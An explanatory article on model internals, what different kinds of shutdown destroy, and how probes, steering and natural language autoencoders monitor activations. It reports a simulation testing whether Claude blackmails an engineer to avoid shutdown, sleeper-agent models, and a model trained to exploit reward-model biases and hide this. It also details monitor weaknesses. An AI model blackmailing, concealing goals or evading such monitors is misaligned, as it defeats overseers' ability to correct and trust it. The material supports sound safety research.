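# Observing an AI model's internals before a shutdown, and monitoring access to deployed systems

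## What is inside a running model, and what does a shutdown end?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates, one small piece at a time, what text should follow. The calculation produces a huge quantity of intermediate numbers, which the computer's operator can record. Researchers can interpret some of these numbers. For instance, they can find signs that a model is representing its situation as a test, even when its written answer doesn't mention this. Observing a model's internals means recording and interpreting these numbers.

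Much of the interest in observing a model's internals before a shutdown comes from safety testing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude, the company's AI model, finds an engineer's plan to shut it down and compromising information about that engineer. The simulation tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail. Claude's written answer may leave out part of what produced it, so researchers also examine the numbers the model computes internally. How much they can learn depends on what exists inside a model while it runs, who can record it, and what disappears when someone switches the model off. "Switching off" can mean at least four events, which destroy very different things.

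### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Before a transformer can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The unfinished sentence "The operator will switch the system" might become six tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an older model, OPT-13B, as a worked example. In that model, each vector holds 5,120 numbers.

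These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in OPT-13B. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The numbers the layers compute are called activations.

Attention works as follows. For the vector xᵢ at position i, the layer multiplies by three matrices that it acquired in training, and so gets a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the key of every token up to and including position i, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

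aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d), with t running from 1 to i

d is the number of entries in each vector. The output is the weighted average of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If the query for "system" lines up closely with the key for "switch", then the value for "switch" has a large weight in the average. Later tokens contribute nothing, because the sum stops at i.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Off" might get 0.8 and "on" 0.1 (the figures are invented). The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities, say "off", and adds it to the text. The text so far, which engineers call the context, is now one token longer, and the calculation starts again for the next position. Written as a formula, the probability of a whole text is a chain of such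 steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they exist from the start, but it has to produce its own tokens one by one. As a result, the last token of an answer never passes through the layers unless someone continues the run.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They generate this text like any other output, one token at a time, and each token joins the context that later tokens depend on. A chain of thought is therefore text the model has written, not a direct record of the activations that produced it, though it can be informative about them.

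### What stays, what goes and what someone writes down

The weights are the billions of numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and running the model doesn't change them, so a model that seems to remember an earlier remark is working from the text in its context. In the memory layout that Kwon and colleagues give for a model with 13 billion weights on a processor with 40 GB of memory, the weights take up about 65 percent, the KV cache close to 30 percent, and everything else, including activations, the rest.

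Activations take up so little memory because they are kept so briefly. Counting just one vector per layer, OPT-13B computes 5,120 × 40, or about 205,000, numbers for every token, but the server keeps most of them only until the next layer has run, then reuses the memory. An operator who wants to save them has to add software that copies them as the model runs. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, the person with the computer can see the neurons and which ones activate, but working out what they mean is very hard.

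Keys and values are an exception, because every later token needs them again. The server stores them in the KV cache (K for key, V for value) to avoid recomputing them at each step. For OPT-13B, Kwon and colleagues give a size of 800 KB per token, which covers two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. A text of 2,048 tokens then needs about 1.6 GB. Newer designs use less memory, and *Jenga* (2025), a paper on memory management, gives about 1.2 GB for 10,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. But texts have also grown longer. In *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed 665,186 requests from coding agents and found a median input of roughly 132,000 tokens. At Llama's rate, one request of that length would need about 16 GB.

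The KV cache is a partial trace of the activations. It contains two transformed versions of each layer's input but lacks the queries, the attention shares and the feed-forward results. It can briefly outlast the request that created it, since a follow-up request that begins with the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds cached keys and values in memory for five minutes by default, or for an hour at extra cost, and deletes them promptly afterwards. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours for its recent models and limits storage of such data on its machines to 24 hours. When memory runs short, servers discard parts of the cache earlier and recompute them from the tokens if a request needs them again.

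The operator also records transcripts, which contain the prompts, outputs, tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the chain of thought. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers. Customers approved for its Zero Data Retention option can have their content left out of these logs, with some exceptions. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default for a group of its models that includes Claude Fable 5.1. Servers also produce metrics, such as the number of tokens in a request and how many of them came from the cache. These metrics show how much work the server did but very little about the content of that work.

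Much of what matters about an AI agent is outside the model. An agent is a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call as text, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the context as more text. The files, databases, websites and other agents that the model reaches through these tools last or end independently of it. OpenAI deletes the data in the containers it hosts for running code when a container expires, but it keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them or they reach a set expiry date. Data sent to a third party's tool server is subject to the third party's rules. An agent can also write notes to a file for a later run to read, and those notes don't depend on the first run's activations surviving.

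### One set of weights, many runs

A run is one continuous use of a model on one conversation or task. A server usually handles several runs at once. Kwon and colleagues describe how it groups requests into a batch and sends them through the same weights, with a separate KV cache for each request. After every step, finished requests leave the batch and new ones can join. One processor may therefore compute the next word of a legal summary and the next part of somebody's program in the same pass.

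Large services also spread their traffic over many machines. Cached keys and values are stored on individual machines, as OpenAI explains, so a request that reaches a different machine has to start again from its text. A conversation's continuity therefore lies mainly in its text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each turn's request contains everything from the previous turn plus the latest exchange. No computation for that conversation needs to happen between turns.

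Only the weights belong to the model as a whole, so "the model's state" usually means the state of one run. If a probe (a small classifier that scores activations for one property) detects the idea of being replaced, that reading applies only to the run it came from. Thousands of other runs on the same weights may be processing unrelated subjects at that moment.

### Four events that people call a shutdown

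The smallest event is the end of a run, which happens when the model produces a token marking the end of its answer, the text reaches its maximum length, or an operator stops the process. The server then frees the memory or keeps the KV cache for a while. Runs end all the time, and this changes neither the weights nor the outside world, so a program that an agent started on another computer may keep running after the agent's run has stopped.

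In the second event, a developer withdraws a deployment. OpenAI uses the status "Shutdown" for a model that no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using the model after the shutdown date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses the word "retired" instead, and requests to a retired model fail.

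Withdrawals are often partial, so news of a retirement does not establish that a model has stopped running. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026, but developers could still use the model through the API, where OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its own platforms on 5 August 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service, which sets its own dates, continued to offer it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that the company had formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but would keep it available to all paying users of its chat service.

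A developer can go further and lock the weights away in storage, where nobody runs them. Companies withdraw models largely because of the cost of serving them, which according to Anthropic rises roughly in line with the number of models served. Storing the weights costs little by comparison. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcripts. The promise does not include activations. It also does not rule out internal use, so Anthropic may still run a retired Claude model.

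Deleting the weights is the only one of the four events that can end a model for good, and only if no copy remains. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot delete those copies.

| | A run ends | The developer withdraws the deployment | The developer locks the weights away | The developer deletes the weights |
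|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Survive and serve other runs | Usually survive, and may still run elsewhere | Survive, unused | Gone, unless a copy exists |
| Activations | Gone, unless someone recorded them | Only recordings remain | Only recordings remain | Only recordings remain |
| KV cache | May last minutes or hours | Gone once it expires | Gone once it expires | Useless without the weights |
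| Transcript, including any chain of thought | Survives as long as the operator keeps it | Same | Same | Same, but nobody can run it through the model again |
| Server metrics and tools' own logs | Each has its own retention period | Same | Same | Same |
| Files, tools, other agents | Survive; programs already started may continue | Survive; agents that relied on the model need another | Same | Same |
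| New runs | Possible | Possible only where access remains | Possible if the developer brings the weights back | Impossible without a copy |

Some of Anthropic's safety tests use fictional scenarios in which the company is going to take the model offline and replace it, which is a withdrawal. But when the test finishes, only a run ends. The activations of interest belong to that run and would disappear when it ended, even if the company never withdrew the model.

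The time available differs just as much. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. A single run can be over in seconds. This raises the questions of what an observer can read from a model's activations before the run ends, and what someone could read later, since the weights and the transcript often survive when the activations do not.

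## How can activations be read while the model runs?

Reading activations during a run has to keep pace with the model and take little enough computation to apply to every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having a second language model check each exchange could double the cost of a service if that model is about as capable as the one it checks. Probes need much less computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that might lead to significant harm, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

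### Linear probes

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation vector h from one layer at one token and calculates

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each coefficient by the matching number and adds up the results. The probe flags the token if the score, w·h + b, is above zero, which is the same as w·h being greater than −b.

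A developer finds w and b from labelled examples. They run texts with and without some property through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, and look for coefficients that separate the two groups. One simple method is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, and the property is "the model is about to be replaced". Activations from texts with this property average (1.0, 0.2, 0.8), and activations from other texts average (0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The difference gives w = (0.8, 0, 0.4). The middle coefficient is zero because the groups don't differ there. The point halfway between the averages is (0.6, 0.2, 0.6), where w·h is 0.48 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.72. This value can serve as the threshold, so b = −0.72. A new activation of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0.72 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.92, which is above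 the threshold, so the probe flags it.

Developers usually find w and b by logistic regression, which converts each score z into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then adjusts w and b until those numbers are close to the labels. The activation in the example has a score of 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, which converts to about 0.55. Developers rarely leave the threshold at the midpoint. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, so they choose it on a separate set of examples according to which mistake is worse. The share of alarms that are correct in live use also depends on how rare the property is.

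Linear probes can be trained on small, generic datasets. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes probes trained this way for models with a hidden tendency to misbehave in certain situations. The datasets contained no information specific to those models.

But a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property the developer intended. If every training text about replacement contained the word "shutdown", the probe might only detect that word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined this problem in probes that detect harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that merely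 sounded harmful.

The developer also has to choose which tokens to read activations from. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests whether a model's decision to call a tool can be predicted from activations taken just before the first token of the chain of thought, at several points along it, and at its end. A probe can therefore read activations before the model has written anything.

### From token scores to one verdict

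A probe produces a score for every token, but an operator needs one decision about the whole conversation. Averaging the scores works if the evidence is spread through the text. Taking the highest score works better when the evidence is brief, although one odd token can then cause a false alarm.

A moving average is a compromise. If sⱼ is the score at token j, the running value is

mⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·mⱼ₋₁

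and the verdict depends on the highest value that m reaches. With α = 0.5 and a start at zero, the scores 0, 4, 0, 0 give a highest value of 2, while 0, 4, 4, 4 give 3.5. At a threshold of 3, the probe ignores the single spike and flags the sustained one. The server only has to remember one number between tokens, so this is easy to do live.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. For each token it computes a relevance q·yⱼ and a value v·yⱼ, where yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and q and v are vectors that the probe acquires in training. Its output is the weighted average

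Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Kramár and colleagues show that the server can keep the sums in the numerator and denominator and add one term to each when a new token arrives, so it doesn't need to go over the whole text again at every token.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

The choice between these methods matters most when texts are very long. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this when they built probes for the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to check users' prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions.

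The researchers took activations from one middle layer of the model. Their training mixture had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks. The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. It included benign prompts about security, longer conversations, and prompts with large amounts of code. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

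Two of the older designs missed most attacks in long inputs. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of long ones. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the high scores from a harmful request. Suppose that a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and that all other tokens in the prompt score −1. The average score is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but about −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

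An attention probe has a milder version of this problem. If it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request gets 99.9 percent of the total weight in the 200-token prompt. In the long prompt, which has 899,900 other tokens, its share falls to 10 percent and the output drops to about −0.4. The attention probe in the study missed 87.88 percent of long attacks.

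A linear probe with a moving average had the opposite weakness, flagging 13.55 percent of long benign prompts. It missed only 1.73 percent of long attacks, because a short burst of high scores is enough to raise the average.

The researchers tried training an attention probe on long prompts, and it missed only 1.34 percent of long attacks. However, the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. They therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

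One such design, called MultiMax, uses the highest value v·yⱼ of any token instead of the average. It does this for several vectors v and adds up the results. Extra benign text can't dilute a maximum, and one version missed 0.4 percent of long attacks. But longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one benign token in a million scored too high by accident, and these accidents were independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59 percent chance of containing at least one. The version that missed 0.4 percent of long attacks flagged 7.76 percent of long benign prompts, and another version, with more vectors, flagged 82.14 percent.

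For further experiments, the researchers selected a probe that combines attention with a maximum. It slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average. A harmful request therefore shares weight only with nearby tokens, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. This probe missed 3.03 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 percent of long benign prompts.

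They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions with the best scores. It generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs, and found some similar to MultiMax on its own. The final AlphaEvolve probe did about as well as the sliding window. The probe was trained on short inputs, but the search used some long prompts to score candidates, so its success on long inputs isn't purely due to generalising from short ones.

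The table gives the main error rates in percent. The "combined error" is a weighted average over all the test sets.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long benign prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |
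| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.35 |
| Sliding window with attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |
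| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 3.71 |

The combined error is much lower than many of the individual error rates because the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They did this because attacks are very rare and they wanted to leave ordinary users almost undisturbed. The selected probe has a combined error of 2.64 percent even though it missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. The individual miss rates are more informative for someone who wants to find every instance of a rare state in a model.

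In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the language models Flash and Pro both have lower combined errors than any probe. These results fit the paper's claim that the best probes are comparable to these models at a fraction of the cost better than its stronger claim elsewhere that one probe outperformed all the language models. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. It also did better than Flash on benign questions about security, flagging 6.71 percent of the short ones, compared with Flash's 14.09 percent.

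Some of the difference between probes can be luck, because the result of training depends partly on the random numbers it starts from. The researchers therefore trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. They then resampled these results to see how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat the plain linear and attention probes in more than 99 percent of comparisons. It beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were equally good.

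### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The system sends only the prompts with scores in between to the language model. With thresholds of −2 and 3 (invented figures), it would immediately accept a prompt with a score of −4 and flag one with a score of 5, but pass one with a score of 1 to the language model.

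The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower combined error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. The share of prompts sent to Flash is 8 percent in the main results but about 3 percent in an appendix. The error ranges of most settings overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the exact ranking. The cost saving is far larger than any of these uncertainties.

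Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates above come from the researchers' test sets, not from that deployment. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Their study covers only inputs. The researchers did not test whether a probe could flag a run partway through, while the model was writing or acting. This limitation matters more for observing a model before a shutdown.

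### Following an answer as it is written

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations and scores the exchange at every token while Claude generates its answer, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete.

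Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may turn harmful later. If training treats every token alike, the probe sees that paragraph once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless", and learns to give it a probability of one half. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the tokens. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score zₜ, and then weight the training error at token t by

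exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token that already looks harmless has a very low score and hardly counts, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily. In live use, a moving average replaces the average over 16 tokens.

Unlike Google's probe, this one uses activations from all the layers. Using fewer layers gave worse results in Anthropic's tests. The probe still takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a comparable probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

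Anthropic's system is also a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and those that score above a threshold go to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. When human testers tried to get round the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other.

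Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's verdicts have no effect on users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single language-model classifier that examined everything.

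Anthropic has since extended the approach to other kinds of misuse. It introduced probes that flag potential misuse in real time when it released Claude Opus 4.6 (Fortune, *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*).

The companies built these probes to detect what users are trying to do, but a developer could train a probe in the same way to detect whether a model represents its own replacement. The error rates from these studies would not apply to that probe. Each study had thousands of examples of a fairly concrete property, and it is much harder to establish which texts make a model represent that it is about to be replaced.

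### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

The vector w = (0.8, 0, 0.4) from the earlier example is also a concept vector, a direction in the activations that is associated with one concept. Researchers often obtain such vectors by subtracting averages, as in that example. A probe turns the reading into a yes or no, but researchers using a concept vector are often more interested in how strongly the activations point in its direction. They can plot this strength for each token in a run to see where the concept becomes more or less active.

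Both methods only find concepts that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits activations into many candidate features without labels. It first computes the strength of each feature i,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

and then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + d₀

Training on a large number of activations sets the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants by minimising |h − ĥ|² + λΣᵢfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The network typically has far more features than h has numbers, but only a few are above zero for any one token.

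Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If feature 8,112 is active mainly in passages about being replaced, they might call it "replacement". That name is an interpretation, since the feature may also be active in passages they didn't look at. One concept may also be divided among several features, and the autoencoder may miss a concept entirely because its reconstruction is never perfect.

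An autoencoder can run live but takes more computation than a probe. Computing 50,000 features takes 50,000 dot products per token, while a linear probe on the same layer takes one. An operator who already knows which feature matters can compute only that one, with about as much computation as a probe. Considerably more work per reading is needed for other methods, which describe activations in words or partly trace the steps from a particular prompt to its answer.

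### Steering as a test of cause

A probe can be accurate even if what it detects doesn't affect the model's behaviour. For instance, test scenarios often have an artificial style. A probe for "this is a test" might detect that style, while the model's behaviour depends on something else. The probe's readings would then correlate with the behaviour, even though the style doesn't help cause it.

Steering is the standard way to check. Researchers add a multiple of the concept vector to the activations during a run,

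h′ = h + αv

and see whether the model behaves differently. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 times (0.8, 0, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) gives (1.3, 0.5, 0.7), and w·h rises from 0.92 to 1.32. The rise itself is no discovery, since it follows from the arithmetic. The discovery, if there is one, is in how often the model then behaves in a certain way over many runs, compared with runs at α = 0. Anthropic has used this test with a vector for "desperate".

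Researchers also need a control, commonly a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what a model does. If the concept vector changes the behaviour and random vectors don't, the direction has a causal influence. That influence may still have played no part in the original run, where the activation may have been too weak to matter. Subtracting the vector is often more informative here. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the model was probably relying on the concept. If nothing changes, researchers learn less, since the model may also represent the same information in other directions.

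Steering doesn't require changing the weights. *VERS* (2026) steered a small model inside vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, using added software that stored only a vector and a schedule for applying it. But steering changes the run, so an operator who wants to know what a model is representing before a shutdown has to read the activations without altering them and do any steering in separate runs.

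### What has to exist beforehand

A run may last only a few seconds, so the developer has to build the probe and set its threshold beforehand. Building the probe requires labelled examples, including some that seem to have the property but don't. Without these, the probe may flag every text that merely mentions a shutdown. The developer also needs separate examples, as close as possible to live use, to set the threshold.

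The probe has to fit the model because its coefficients refer to particular positions in a particular layer, and another model's vectors may have a different number of entries or use the same positions differently. Closely related models are a partial exception. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* covers four families of models, and in each the researchers trained a probe on a base model and applied it to two successors. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. A vector rotated by 35 degrees still keeps about 82 percent of its length along the old direction, which helps explain this result.

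A probe that ranks prompts well can still have a bad threshold. If every score rose by 2, the ranking would stay the same, but many more prompts would cross the threshold. The same study found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. A developer who updates a model therefore has to check the probe again, even if the update seems small.

The serving system has to make activations available. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that standard systems report things like memory use and errors, but offer only limited access to the numbers inside the model. This is partly because serving software gets its speed from running long sequences of operations on the graphics processor without interruption, and a simple instruction to copy activations can force it into a slower mode. Even in that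 mode, attention shares can't be read without changing the fast attention programs, which never write them out.

Add-on software can solve much of the problem of reading activations while a model runs. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that can save selected internal states without changing the model's output, or alter those states to steer the model. Yu and colleagues built a system that copies activations to a reserved area on the graphics processor, then moves them to the main computer in the background. It slowed large-batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and live serving by about 6 percent on average.

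A probe that runs next to the model only has to send out a score for each token. Saving the activations themselves means sending far more data. At two bytes per number, OPT-13B's 205,000 numbers per token would come to about 410 MB per second on a server that processes 1,000 tokens a second. When activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, Yu and colleagues' system can either make the model wait or leave some requests unrecorded. An operator who wants a complete record of a run's last seconds has to make the model wait.

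## What does translating activations into words add?

A probe can only detect what its developer trained it to detect. Suppose a model replies in Russian to an English message. A developer could build a probe for "the user's first language is Russian", but only after suspecting that the model represents the user this way. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, can give the developer that idea. But language models can write plausible text from very little evidence, so part of a description may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activation.

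### Questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LATENTQA*, trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer free-form questions about the original model's activations, a task they call LatentQA. They fed the original's layer 15 activations into the copy's input, where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go. They then added a question, such as "What is the assistant's persona?", and trained the copy to write the answer.

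This requires activations for which somebody already knows the answer. The researchers put an instruction before an ordinary prompt, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The model replied "It be blue, matey". Another language model then wrote questions and answers about such cases, including the answer that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The dataset has 16,732 examples about goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

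The copy could take a shortcut by finding the word "pirate" in the activations for the instruction. So for some of the training, the researchers supplied only the activations for the question about the sky, which still contain traces of the instruction because of attention.

In one test, a hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be a famous person. The trained copy received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole visible conversation. The copy identified the persona 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 on a list of 25 scientists. In one case, the visible answers fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who each worked on codebreaking, and the copy correctly chose Shannon.

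LatentQA lets an observer choose a question after the run, but the observer still has to ask one, and its wording can influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar question-answering models and found that simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered the models' scores by about 10 percent.

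### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper needs no question. It uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which processes text as usual and whose weights stay frozen. The second is the verbalizer. It receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with the activation h itself in place of one token's vector, and writes an explanation z. The third is the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z without access to h, and computes an estimate ĥ of the original activation:

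h → z → ĥ

Where a sparse autoencoder has a list of features in the middle, a natural language autoencoder has a piece of text.

Training tries to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² as small as possible. The reconstructor's weights change after each batch so that its estimates move closer to the originals. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of explanation that led to good reconstructions. The researchers report the result as

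score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15 (invented figures), the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper, which include ones for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

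This calculation doesn't require z to be true, or even to be in English. If the verbalizer wrote "qx7" for legal texts and "zzk" for recipes, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the score would rise. Something like this happened in early experiments, where some runs degenerated into garbled text while their scores improved.

The researchers dealt with this by first training both models on ordinary prose. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off partway and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This training alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later reinforcement learning, the researchers penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The training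 descriptions were another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

A separate problem is whether the explanations are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples fits this argument. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention. The wrong title still indicates the right subject, so it may help the reconstructor.

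*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activation and grounded in it.

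### What the explanations have uncovered

The Russian reply comes from Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Explanations of the activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, the first plausible cue for Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Before reading the explanations, nobody had a reason to build a probe for the user's supposed first language.

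Anthropic tested this use more systematically with an auditing game. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive to please reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The variant had trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

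The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to establish in its report that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the target had odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent without it, according to Anthropic.

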